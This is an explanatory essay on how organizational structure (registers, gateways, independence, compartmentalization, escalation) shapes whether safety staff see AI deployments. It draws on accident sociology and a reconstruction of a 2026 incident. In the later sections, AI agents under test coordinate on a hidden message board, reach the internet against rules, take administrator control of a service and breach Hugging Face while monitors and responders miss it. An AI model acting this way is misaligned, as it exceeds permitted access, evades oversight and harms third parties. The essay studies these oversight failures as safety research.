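# How organizational structure shapes whether AI deployments stay visible to safety staff

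## What it means for safety staff to see an AI deployment

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to find and limit the harm it may do. At developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, these people work on safety teams and on alignment teams, which try to make models pursue what their makers intend. At a bank or hospital that buys its AI, the job falls to security, risk and compliance staff. The term "safety function" covers both groups. Its members can deal only with the systems they know about, and what they know depends partly on how the organization is structured, including who has to ask before starting something, which teams talk to each other, who may see a secret project and who can order a halt.

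Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organization that built or bought it, whether or not the system ever reaches a customer. It includes research, training, evaluation (testing a model's abilities and behavior) and everyday office work. An internal-only model is one that its developer runs but does not plan to release. A common example is the "helpful-only" model, which researchers use for experiments and which complies with every request, including harmful ones.

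Most writers define internal deployment more narrowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, restricts the term to systems available only to "the developing organization", which excludes a hospital using purchased software. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also separates internal deployment from development, when people are still building a tool that is not yet in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each.

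The narrow sense works for writing regulations, but a safety team could hold a complete list of "deployments" in that sense and know nothing about a model in training that may already be executing code on real machines. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure.

### Internal use at AI developers in late 2026

Much of AI developers' internal use of their models now runs through agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent can work alone for minutes or hours, as OpenAI pointed out in *How agents are transforming work* (2026), whereas a chatbot waits for the user after each answer. Unreleased models write code, run experiments and undergo evaluations, sometimes all in the same week.

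OpenAI has published the most detailed numbers, in two reports with the same main title. The September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports that as of mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in the company's research organization. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. In January, researchers mostly asked agents for code. By August, they were also delegating a good deal of technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but very little high-level planning.

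The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the report estimated that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October. Both figures are imperfect measures of growth. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the tasks they hand over, and the dollar figure is based on list prices, so it rises when people switch to a more expensive model.

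Even so, use is clearly growing. Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, bases that estimate on a trend fitted to the same kind of spending data. If the number of deployments grew in step with spending, which nobody has shown, a three-month-old list of them would cover about an eighth of what is running today.

Anthropic has published less of this kind, but it told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress "dramatically accelerated" by AI. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed it, based on an investigation by colleagues at the evaluation group METR who had deep access to the company.

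Visibility to safety staff matters mainly because, as Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025, the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, where no outsider sees them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues expected the gap between internal use and release to widen, because a model that can do the work of scarce AI researchers may be worth more to its owner in-house than on the market, and because secrecy makes it harder for competitors to know what a company has. Some systems might then never be released. They also suspected that safeguards would be weaker for internal use, since safeguards often reduce capability and an internal user is less likely than a customer to damage the company's reputation. They called this suspicion speculative because there was no public information about it.

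Kwon and Casper also note that a released product produces complaints from users, analyses by independent researchers and stories in the press, whatever its maker chooses to disclose, while a system in internal use produces none of these. Apart from whatever the law makes a company report, this leaves the company's own safety staff as almost the only group able to notice trouble and act on it. If they cannot see the deployment either, no other group is in place to catch what they miss.

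### Five links from a running system to a decision

A deployment is visible to safety staff when they know that it exists, who owns it and what it does, they can report this to someone, and that person is able to stop it. Any of these five conditions can fail on its own.

Safety staff first have to know that a deployment exists. This is difficult because deployments keep changing, and two people could honestly disagree about how many there are. Some organizations appear to let employees fine-tune a base model, or train it further on their own data. Stix and colleagues noted that the resulting variants are difficult to track and that other employees may reuse them without checking. Kwon and Casper described internal systems that call on other systems, modify the code those systems depend on and change continuously, with no release date to prompt a review.

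Safety staff also need to know who owns a deployment and what it is for. If its entry in a register (a list of the AI systems in use) is only "agent, research cluster", a safety researcher with a concern won't know whom to contact. The owner is harder to identify when agents start other agents, because the person responsible for a process may not have launched it directly.

Third, something has to record what the system does. OpenAI noted in September that its metrics of agent use "cover most, but not all, usage", because the tools change so fast. Those metrics measure research productivity, so the safety teams' records may be more or less complete. Still, even a company with good reason to measure its agent use, and the skill to do it, had not captured all of it.

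Fourth, somebody must read the record, or have another model read it and flag the odd parts. With three hours of agent activity for each hour of human work, people cannot read everything, and an unread log is useful mainly for investigations afterwards. Researchers do see a fair amount of what their agents do. OpenAI found that, in the six months to July, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. But a researcher using an agent wants the task finished, and safety staff learn what the researcher notices only if it is passed on to them.

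The last step is for the finding to reach someone who can act on it. Sometimes every step works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access to the model and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

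Small losses add up quickly. Suppose a company has 2,000 AI deployments and every entry in its register gives an owner and a purpose, so one figure covers the first two links.

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Deployments left | Share of all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register, with owner and purpose | 95% | 1,900 | 95% |
| Activity recorded | 90% | 1,710 | 85.5% |
| Record read | 50% | 855 | 42.8% |
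| Finding passed to someone who can act | 80% | 684 | 34.2% |

The last figure is the product 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80, or about 34%. A manager who looked only at the register would believe the company could see 95% of its AI.

Multiplying the shares works only because each is a share of the deployments counted in the previous one. The 90% is a share of registered deployments, so it leaves out the 100 that were never registered. If a company had registered only half of its deployments, recording 90% of those would cover only 45% of the total. A figure for coverage, the share of deployments or activity that someone records or reviews, therefore means little without the total.

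In this example, getting people to read more of the records would help more than perfecting the register. If they read three-quarters of the records instead of half, the final figure would rise from 34% to 51%. Improving the register from 95% to 100% would raise it only to 36%.

A worse problem is that a count of visible deployments doesn't show whether the dangerous ones are among them. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 are dangerous. If they are spread evenly, someone who can act learns of about seven. If all 20 are among the 100 unregistered deployments, no one who can act learns of any, though the overall share is still 34%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the company. Untracked variants and hurried experiments are easy to overlook and may also have the fewest safeguards, which would make dangerous deployments more likely to go unseen. But a developer may watch its strongest models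 most closely. In August 2026, OpenAI began to require that its Astra model run only in higher-security research environments, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities.

### Five features of the organization

Whether the links hold depends partly on technology and partly on how the organization divides work, knowledge and authority. Five structural features come up repeatedly.

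A required gateway is a technical or administrative point that every deployment must pass, such as a shared interface to the models, a request for computing power or the approval of a purchase. It can record deployments without relying on anyone to remember to report them. It can also be used to slow or stop work. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service that provided isolated software environments for its training runs, then restored it with many more restrictions, and computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run at the frontier.

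A gateway covers only the activity that has to go through it, though. In the week after the August restrictions on Astra, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. OpenAI interpreted this as researchers finding other uses for idle machines, which seems right, and nothing about it was illicit. But a safety team that watched only the new gateway would have seen activity drop by more than half when the total had barely changed.

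Independence is the degree to which safety staff can investigate a project and object to it without relying on the people who run it for budget, promotion or access. Acting on an objection can slow the company's work. When OpenAI withdrew its long-running model for more testing, an employee who posts as roon said this had come "at expense to internal acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *openai shares some alignment problems*). The people whose work is slowed may also have a say in the career of whoever objected.

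A deployment often crosses boundaries between teams and firms. One group trains the model, another runs the machines and perhaps a contractor does the tests, so each sees only part of the deployment. Informal contact used to spread some knowledge between groups, but agents may be reducing that contact. OpenAI reported less traffic in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and falling attendance at the office hours that some teams hold. It took this as a sign that agents now solve such problems. They probably do, but people also learn what their colleagues are running from requests for help.

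Compartmentalization is the deliberate restriction of knowledge about a project to named people. Stix and colleagues distinguished internal systems open to the whole company, to selected teams or to a handful of leaders, and they noted that narrower access leaves fewer people able to misuse the system but also fewer able to hold its users to account. Whether a deployment is visible to safety staff depends heavily on whether the named people include any of them.

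Escalation means passing a warning to people with more authority or a wider view. It goes together with decision rights, the stated authority to pause, stop or restart an activity. OpenAI wrote in September that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". This excludes agents from those decisions but leaves unclear which people make them, and an engineer who finds something alarming overnight needs to know whom to contact.

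Evidence on how much each feature matters is uneven. Sociologists have developed theories of how organizations lose sight of danger, mostly from accidents that did not involve AI. Reports on the incidents of 2026 make it possible to partly reconstruct who knew what, and when. Developers have made statements about their internal AI use, some voluntarily and some because a law requires it, and a few researchers have interviewed or worked alongside safety and ethics staff. For ordinary employers, the evidence includes the long record of shadow IT, the hardware and software that employees use for work without the IT department's knowledge or approval, and newer surveys and network data on its AI equivalent, shadow AI. Audits and field trials are the scarcest kind of evidence but in one respect the most useful, because they can compare what people reported with what was actually there.

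## Sociological theories of how organizations lose sight of risk

Sociologists who study accidents have paid more attention to cases where several people know about a problem and the organization carries on anyway than to cases where someone hides a danger from safety staff. Their theories come from studies of coal tips, spacecraft, spy agencies and schools, and most are at least thirty years old. They blamed features such as layers of management, specialized teams and rules about who may know what, which also exist at AI developers and hospitals.

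### How doubts disappear on the way up

Information usually reaches a decision-maker as somebody else's summary. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from a body of evidence and passing on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient lacks the data, and usually the expertise, to redo the analysis, and so has to decide how far to trust the sender. If the recipient then draws a further conclusion and passes that on, the original doubt can disappear after two steps without anyone lying. The person closest to the evidence gains unusual influence, because everyone above treats that person's judgment as fact.

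Suppose an evaluator runs an AI agent 50 times and sees it try to leave its test environment in two of the runs. A badly configured tool may have caused one of the attempts. The evaluator's manager reports "one or two possible escapes, under investigation", and the monthly summary for executives says "no confirmed containment issues". Each statement is defensible, but an executive who reads only the summary has no reason to ask for the logs.

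The sociologist Diane Vaughan documented a real chain of this kind at NASA. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Before each flight, engineers took their risk assessments through four levels of review. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top, and no longer included the contradictory data.

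Uncertainty absorption does not require bad motives. But Harold Wilensky, who wrote the part on "organizational intelligence" in Blau, Perrow and colleagues' encyclopedia article *Organizations*, thought they were usually present. Managers use information to judge the people who send it, so subordinates have a reason to make it look good. They are also able to, because they often know much more than headquarters about what is going wrong. Their superiors may prefer not to hear about problems. Wilensky expected the worst distortion in organizations with many ranks and a long promotion ladder that only a few people can climb.

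Specialization may do even more damage than hierarchy, because departments compete and hold back information that could help a rival. A central office can be set up to collect everything, but Wilensky argued that such an office is far from the facts and easily overloaded, and that its single agreed estimate can hide strong disagreement among its experts. The US government tried centralizing intelligence after Pearl Harbor, where urgent warnings about Japan's intentions had not reached the commanders. The reorganized agencies later misled two presidents about Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Vietnam.

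That is a reason not to rely on one central AI safety team with one central register. Wilensky found a more promising arrangement in a study of accounting at seven companies with many factories. Accounting worked best when accountants worked inside the factories, under the factory manager, but looked to the central accounting department for promotion. They knew which factory records to trust and were still independent enough to apply the department's standards.

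Wilensky did not expect any reorganization to cure the problem. As the blog post *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence* (2010) summarizes his reasoning, difficult work needs specialists, control needs hierarchy, coordination needs some centralization and competition needs some secrecy. He expected distortion to vary with an organization's age. In a young, fast-growing company, urgent and unfamiliar problems make people talk across ranks and departments, so its leaders may be better informed than those of an established one. OpenAI and Anthropic probably fit that description better than NASA did in 1986. But Wilensky suspected that urgency stops helping once crises become routine, and that may better describe a company that releases a new model every few months.

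### Warnings that nobody puts together

A warning may also never reach management because no one person has enough information to recognize it. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared public inquiries into three disasters: a coal tip that slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales, a train that hit a heavy road transporter at Hixon in England, and a fire at a leisure center on the Isle of Man.

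In Barry Turner's account, people start with shared beliefs about what is dangerous and rules that match those beliefs. Then, during what he called the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs pile up without anyone noticing or understanding them. This period can last for years. Eventually something happens that nobody can ignore, and people reinterpret everything that came before.

Disaster inquiries suggested several reasons why organizations can overlook a danger for so long. Institutions hold rigid beliefs about where danger lies, and a more visible problem can draw attention away from the serious one. Organizations also discount complaints from outsiders. At Aberfan, where 116 children and 28 adults died in 1966, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board three years earlier about the tip above the school.

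Hixon is the better example of scattered knowledge. The level crossing's automatic barriers gave 24 seconds' warning of a train, but a transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer at walking pace needed longer than that to cross. Under the railway's procedure, drivers of slow loads were supposed to telephone the signalman first, but neither the haulage crew nor their police escort did. The relevant knowledge was split between organizations, since the railway knew how little time the barriers allowed and the crew knew how slow their vehicle was.

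AI deployments split between several firms have the same structure. A list of known hazards would help each firm only with hazards that somebody has already recognized, and that recognition is missing during an incubation period.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

People at NASA recognized the hazard that destroyed Challenger, at least at first. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying because they feared the effect of the forecast cold on the rings, but managers launched anyway. After the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986, the accepted explanation was that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had broken safety rules and overridden their engineers.

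Vaughan began with the same belief. She wanted a case of organizational misconduct and chose Challenger because of the rule violations. In the 13th month of the project, after going back to the original documents, she concluded that the supposed violations complied with NASA's rules. The commission had been angry, for example, that a manager repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint after severe O-ring damage in 1985. At NASA, a launch constraint was meant to trigger an extra review, and a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place. The commission also cited a 1977 memo in which the NASA technician Leon Ray supposedly called the joint's design unacceptable. Ray had written that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and he later helped change it.

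Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, attributes NASA's decision to keep flying with a seal it knew was eroding to the normalization of deviance rather than to rule-breaking. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They then identified a local cause, fixed it, calculated that the joint could tolerate the damage and reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. Several flights came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm the analysis. Engineers judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted, so when worse damage appeared, it seemed only a little worse than normal.

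Something similar can happen to a bank's risk limits, as it did at JPMorgan before the "London Whale" trading losses of 2012. It could easily happen with AI agents too. Their odd behavior often has a local explanation, such as a faulty tool or an ambiguous instruction, so a team could explain every case correctly and still miss the pattern across cases.

Vaughan gave two reasons why the engineers believed for so long that the risk was acceptable. One was the culture of production, in which engineers and managers regarded trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. The other was structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure and its relations with regulators keep people from understanding work they don't do. Distance, rank and technical language all contribute. Rules that make people circulate more information can worsen the problem, because the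 extra paperwork goes unread.

At NASA, structural secrecy concealed how serious the O-ring damage was, even though the damage itself was common knowledge. Senior reviewers had so much information about so many parts that they relied on briefings from the engineers who had done the work, and they could challenge only what those engineers presented. A safety team at an AI developer could likewise have every deployment in its register and every log on its servers, and still depend on the project's own staff to explain which anomalies matter.

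Distance did conceal important facts on the night before the launch, when 34 people at three sites discussed it by telephone. Thiokol's representatives muted the line to talk privately, and its managers reversed their engineers' recommendation. When they rejoined the call, people at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere had expected a cancellation. Some participants with relevant information kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently or thought it was not their place to speak.

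Nobody on the call had plotted O-ring damage against temperature for all previous flights. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers did so and found a clear relationship. Even a simple count would have been alarming. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the joint that failed had one O-ring anomaly in the first nine missions, but more than half of the missions from the tenth onward had at least one. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at the NASA center responsible for the boosters, admitted that "the data just jumps off the page at you" once somebody assembled the figures.

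Vaughan's disagreement with the commission affects which remedies are likely to work. Stricter rules and punishment should help if managers knowingly broke the rules, but would do little if everybody was following them. In that case, it would make more sense to change who examines the evidence and whether anyone looks at all the cases together. Her reading seems better supported, since it rests on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents as well as testimony and interviews. Still, engineers write such documents partly to show that they followed procedure, so the files may make them look more comfortable with the risk than they were.

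### Safety staff who depend on the people they check

NASA employed safety staff to notice trends like the one in the O-rings. But no witness mentioned these staff when the commission took testimony about the launch, and nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference. The commission called this "the silent safety program".

Part of the trouble was understaffing. NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a headquarters staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality assurance, and another spent 10%. Reporting lines were also a problem. At the Marshall center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. In 1983, NASA also stopped requiring project offices to report most flight safety problems to the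 next level of management. The official who submitted the change later said it was meant to streamline the system.

In *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990), Vaughan concluded that autonomy and interdependence had weakened NASA's safety regulators. Autonomy meant that NASA and its contractors ran their own affairs, which made hazards hard for anyone else to discover, monitor or investigate. Interdependence meant that regulators depended on the organization they were regulating, which made it harder for them to press objections. A safety unit inside the agency got its information and resources from the engineers and programs it reviewed. The outside safety panel was more independent, but it inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already decided it was serious.

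Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia. Insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its left wing during launch in January 2003. Hot gas entered through the damage when the shuttle returned on February 1, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers who studied the strike during the flight had the right expertise but little direct connection to the managers running the mission. It called this lack of direct connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication.

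Foam had a history much like that of the O-rings. The original design did not allow for foam strikes, but they were so frequent that NASA came to treat them as a maintenance problem and classify them as "in-family", meaning within past experience. When a large piece came off in October 2002, managers gave it a lower status than earlier cases. Vaughan recounts that a few days after the Columbia accident, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as a probable cause.

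After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress ordered NASA to create separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programs they oversaw. The Challenger commission asked for an independent safety office in 1986. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's field centers still got most of their money from activities they were supposed to oversee. A review team also complained in 1999 that NASA's safety organization was not independent enough.

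To break the pattern, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, run the hazard-reporting systems, analyze trends and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, in a report by Warwick for FlightGlobal.

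Control of the reporting systems is probably the most useful item on that list for AI. Even with its own budget, a safety team knows only what project staff tell it unless it has its own access to the data. But separation can also reduce a safety team's influence. The same board complained that NASA's system safety engineers were cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence design. Wilensky's accountants, who worked in the factory but whose careers lay outside it, look like a better model than a safety team in a different building.

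The Columbia investigation is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it seems, because she advised the board and its report cites her book. She later described in *NASA Revisited* how the investigation came to use sociology. The evidence about funding is more independent, since the auditors and the 1999 review team had reached similar conclusions before the accident.

### Programs on paper and the uses of ignorance

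NASA's first briefings to the Columbia board described a cautious organization in which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board concluded that this "did not reflect reality". In their 1977 paper *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this kind of gap between an organization's description of itself and its practice decoupling.

In their account, organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. Parents, funders and regulators would stop treating a school as legitimate without certified teachers, or a hospital without committees. These structures often fit the daily work badly, and sometimes they conflict with each other. Following them strictly would disrupt the work, but abandoning them would damage the organization's reputation. So the organization keeps the structures, lets the work diverge from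 them and avoids inspecting too closely whether the two match, while everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

The same could easily happen to an AI register. Customers and regulators ask whether a company has one, the company creates one, and a quarterly email asks teams to update it. The people who maintain it may be sincere, but if nobody compares the register with what is running on the machines, the company has no way to discover that the two no longer match.

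The sociologist Linsey McGoey argued in *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) that not knowing can be an asset, because it helps people and institutions deny liability after a crisis. Her main example was the US Food and Drug Administration's handling of Ketek, an antibiotic later linked to liver failure. She suggested that the parties to such disputes may compete to show how little they knew. A company whose legal duties begin only when it learns of a danger has a similar reason not to look for one.

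Strategic ignorance and structural secrecy can leave an organization with the same gaps in its knowledge, so telling them apart takes evidence about motives. One useful sign is how people act when finding out would be easy and inexpensive. A safety team that lacks the money to monitor 2,000 deployments may be ignorant through no one's fault. If managers switch off logging that costs almost nothing, or tell an engineer not to put a concern in writing, McGoey's explanation, strategic ignorance, becomes much more plausible.

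### Organizations that keep sight of hazards

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues objected that some organizations handle dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control, electricity supply and US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s, and their work became known as high-reliability theory. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the theory holds that good design and management can make up for inevitable human shortcomings. The main rival view, Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, holds that complex technology makes some failures unavoidable.

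La Porte and Paula Consolini, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), described how authority shifts in such organizations. In quiet periods, a carrier runs by rank and written procedure. When aircraft land every minute or so, whoever has the relevant knowledge makes the decisions, and even a very junior sailor can halt a landing. Several people monitor the same operation, so others soon notice one person's mistake.

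Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarized this research as five habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in these organizations treat small errors as symptoms of larger problems, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to expertise over rank. In one story they retell, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent airborne planes to land elsewhere, and the next day he commended the seaman at a ceremony.

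That incident is the opposite of what Wilensky describes in hierarchies, where people conceal bad news because it will count against them. It suggests that leaders can change how reporting a problem affects the person who reports it. It is less clear whether AI developers could copy the carriers' other practices. Carrier crews repeat much the same operations thousands of times, in view of one another, and they know what a crash looks like. AI developers run systems that change every few weeks, on machines that nobody watches directly, and their staff may disagree about what counts as a failure.

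Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, a study of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, also challenges the theory. Sagan found many close calls, along with organizations that had reasons to play them down, even though the absence of an accidental nuclear detonation had made the system look highly reliable. He judged that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better. The Columbia board drew on both theories but thought neither was entirely suitable for explaining the accident.

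### The problem of hindsight

Apart from the high-reliability work, most of these theories are based on failures. After a disaster, investigators with subpoena powers search the files for warnings, and in any large organization they will find some. If they found scattered warnings before 95% of disasters, and an equally thorough search found them at 90% of similar organizations that had no disaster, warnings would be only about 1.06 times as common in the first group. They would then be very little help in identifying which organizations are in danger. Turner's inquiries could not supply the second figure, because public inquiries don't examine coal tips that never collapsed.

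Vaughan reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions from documents written at the time, in order to see the O-rings as engineers saw them before the Challenger accident. The Columbia board tried to do the same with the foam. This method guards against calling a signal obvious when it was not, but it doesn't correct the bias that comes from studying only failures. To address that, Vaughan studied air traffic control, which mostly gets things right. The biographical note in Vaughan (2024), an article comparing Challenger with air traffic control, calls her book on controllers a "negative case", one in which the bad outcome does not occur.

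Structural secrecy can't by itself explain why Challenger was lost, because by Vaughan's own account it arises from conditions common to all organizations, including the many that never have a disaster. This objection is weaker against the narrower claim that these conditions keep people from knowing things. A researcher can test that claim without waiting for an accident, by listing the AI systems a company is running and asking the safety team which ones they know about.

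### Five predictions about AI deployments

Applied to AI, the theories lead to five predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. Organizations lose sight of AI deployments mainly at boundaries between units. Gaps should cluster where a system passes from one team or firm to another, as at Hixon. If most unseen deployments turn out to sit entirely within one team that has its own safety staff, Turner and Vaughan are a poor guide to AI.

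2. Safety units that depend on the projects they oversee see less. Staff who rely on a project for money, promotion or data should know about fewer of its deployments, and learn of problems later, than staff with their own budget and direct access to the logs. The opposite result is quite possible, because people who work inside a project hear things that outsiders don't. Fieldwork among safety staff can help to separate the effects of closeness from those of dependence.

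3. Voluntary reporting undercounts. When researchers compare what people report with network logs, purchase records or a physical search, the reports should come up short, and by more where an honest answer could cost somebody time or trouble. A close match would count against Wilensky.

4. Formal programs can miss the real work. As it stands, this is almost impossible to refute, since one bad program would confirm it. A sharper version is that having a policy, a committee or a register is a poor predictor of how many deployments safety staff can actually see. If companies with registers consistently do much better in audits than similar companies without them, decoupling is less of a problem than Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests.

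5. Secrecy rules also blind safety staff. Wilensky observed that secrecy shrinks the audience able to criticize a piece of work, and rules against leaks to competitors do not automatically make an exception for colleagues in safety. Safety staff should therefore learn about compartmentalized projects later than about open ones. A developer that gives its most secret models the closest safety review would be a counterexample.

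## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During training and evaluation, agents had been communicating with each other and reaching the internet against OpenAI's rules. Some OpenAI employees had seen this in late May, but the leaders of its security response did not understand it until after an alert on July 19.

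The main sources are two documents that OpenAI published on August 26, a long technical report and a summary called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both are OpenAI's account of its own mistakes, and the independent review published the same day did not examine who knew what.

The agents mostly ran on an internal-only model that a few employees used for research. Testing began on May 7, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). In July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect everything the models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they shared information through an improvised message board on an internal service that supplied them with software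 packages.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first known sighting |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team sees message board activity and disallowed internet access | 0 |
| June 27 | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym evaluation; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | 32 |
| July 5 | An outage leads OpenAI to open a security incident | 40 |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | 42 |
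| July 11–13 | Agents breach Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 51 |
| July 19 | A new alert starts the investigation that finds the cause | 54 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | 55 |

### Three warnings before the breach

In late May, people knew about the run, the agents' actions had been recorded, and a team had looked closely enough to notice an agent on the message board and internet access that the rules did not allow. But the finding did not reach the people who would lead the security response in July.

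OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom the team told, if anyone. The team may have kept the observation to itself, perhaps because it looked like one more strange thing a model had done. Or it may have told a manager who did not pass the information on. A rule about what to report would help in the first case, but in the second, who receives the reports would matter more.

The June 27 warning got further. A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the message board. They therefore knew which system was responsible, what it was for and much of what it was doing. On-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. As far as the published account shows, every step worked up to the decision to let the evaluation continue.

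"Advised" leaves open whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves or were making a recommendation to somebody else. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. An alert about hacking may have seemed unremarkable during a test of hacking, which would be the kind of local explanation that Vaughan found in NASA's handling of the O-rings.

By July 4, the agents' activity had overloaded the package service and knocked it offline. Responders who investigated the next day found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials, reported a flaw to the software's maker and rebuilt the service. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. The responders clearly had the authority to act, but they did not understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI wrote that the board's existence and the significance of the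 agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response.

Those leaders had dealt with a compromised server, so restarting the evaluations on July 7 was reasonable. According to the technical report's timeline, agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

It is odd that the leaders did not know about the board, since responders had identified it eight days earlier. News of the May sighting probably did not pass from one team to another, as Turner and Vaughan would predict. The June finding seems to have been lost within the incident-response function, either between shifts or between the on-call staff and their superiors. March and Simon's uncertainty absorption could explain this, if superiors heard only that there was no need to stop the run. Without the records from June 27, this explanation remains a guess.

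The division between security and alignment work within the safety function may also have contributed. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updates as its review continues, that it had first understood the Hugging Face breach "primarily as a security issue". It later came to see the breach as an alignment failure. Security engineers who find a hole in a server close it, while an alignment researcher is more likely to ask why the agents were looking for holes and whether they will look for another. The July 5 response handled the security problem well, but there is no sign that anyone asked the alignment questions.

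From July 8 until the breach, OpenAI's weak point was reading the transcripts it had of these evaluations. Its automated monitors examined models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. They covered many large training runs and a "significant majority" of employees' use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later gave about 1,300 of the transcripts to two staff members of METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, who described them in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

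People could not have done this reading unaided. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Between July 8 and July 13 they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than 190 hours, or about 24 working days, to look at each one once. The investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

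### Shared credentials and the missing owner

Many of OpenAI's research workloads, the separate jobs running on its machines, logged in to the package service with the same credential. Sharing a credential is common and convenient, but it makes an action harder to trace to its owner.

Suppose 200 workloads share one login and an agent in one of them posts a message. The service's log correctly records the time, login and message, but an investigator has to match the entry against other logs to find out which workload it came from. Ten messages from ten agents also look much like ten messages from one agent, so a widespread problem can be mistaken for a single faulty run. The investigator has a reason to hesitate before revoking the login, because doing so would cut off all 200 workloads, including 199 that may have done nothing wrong.

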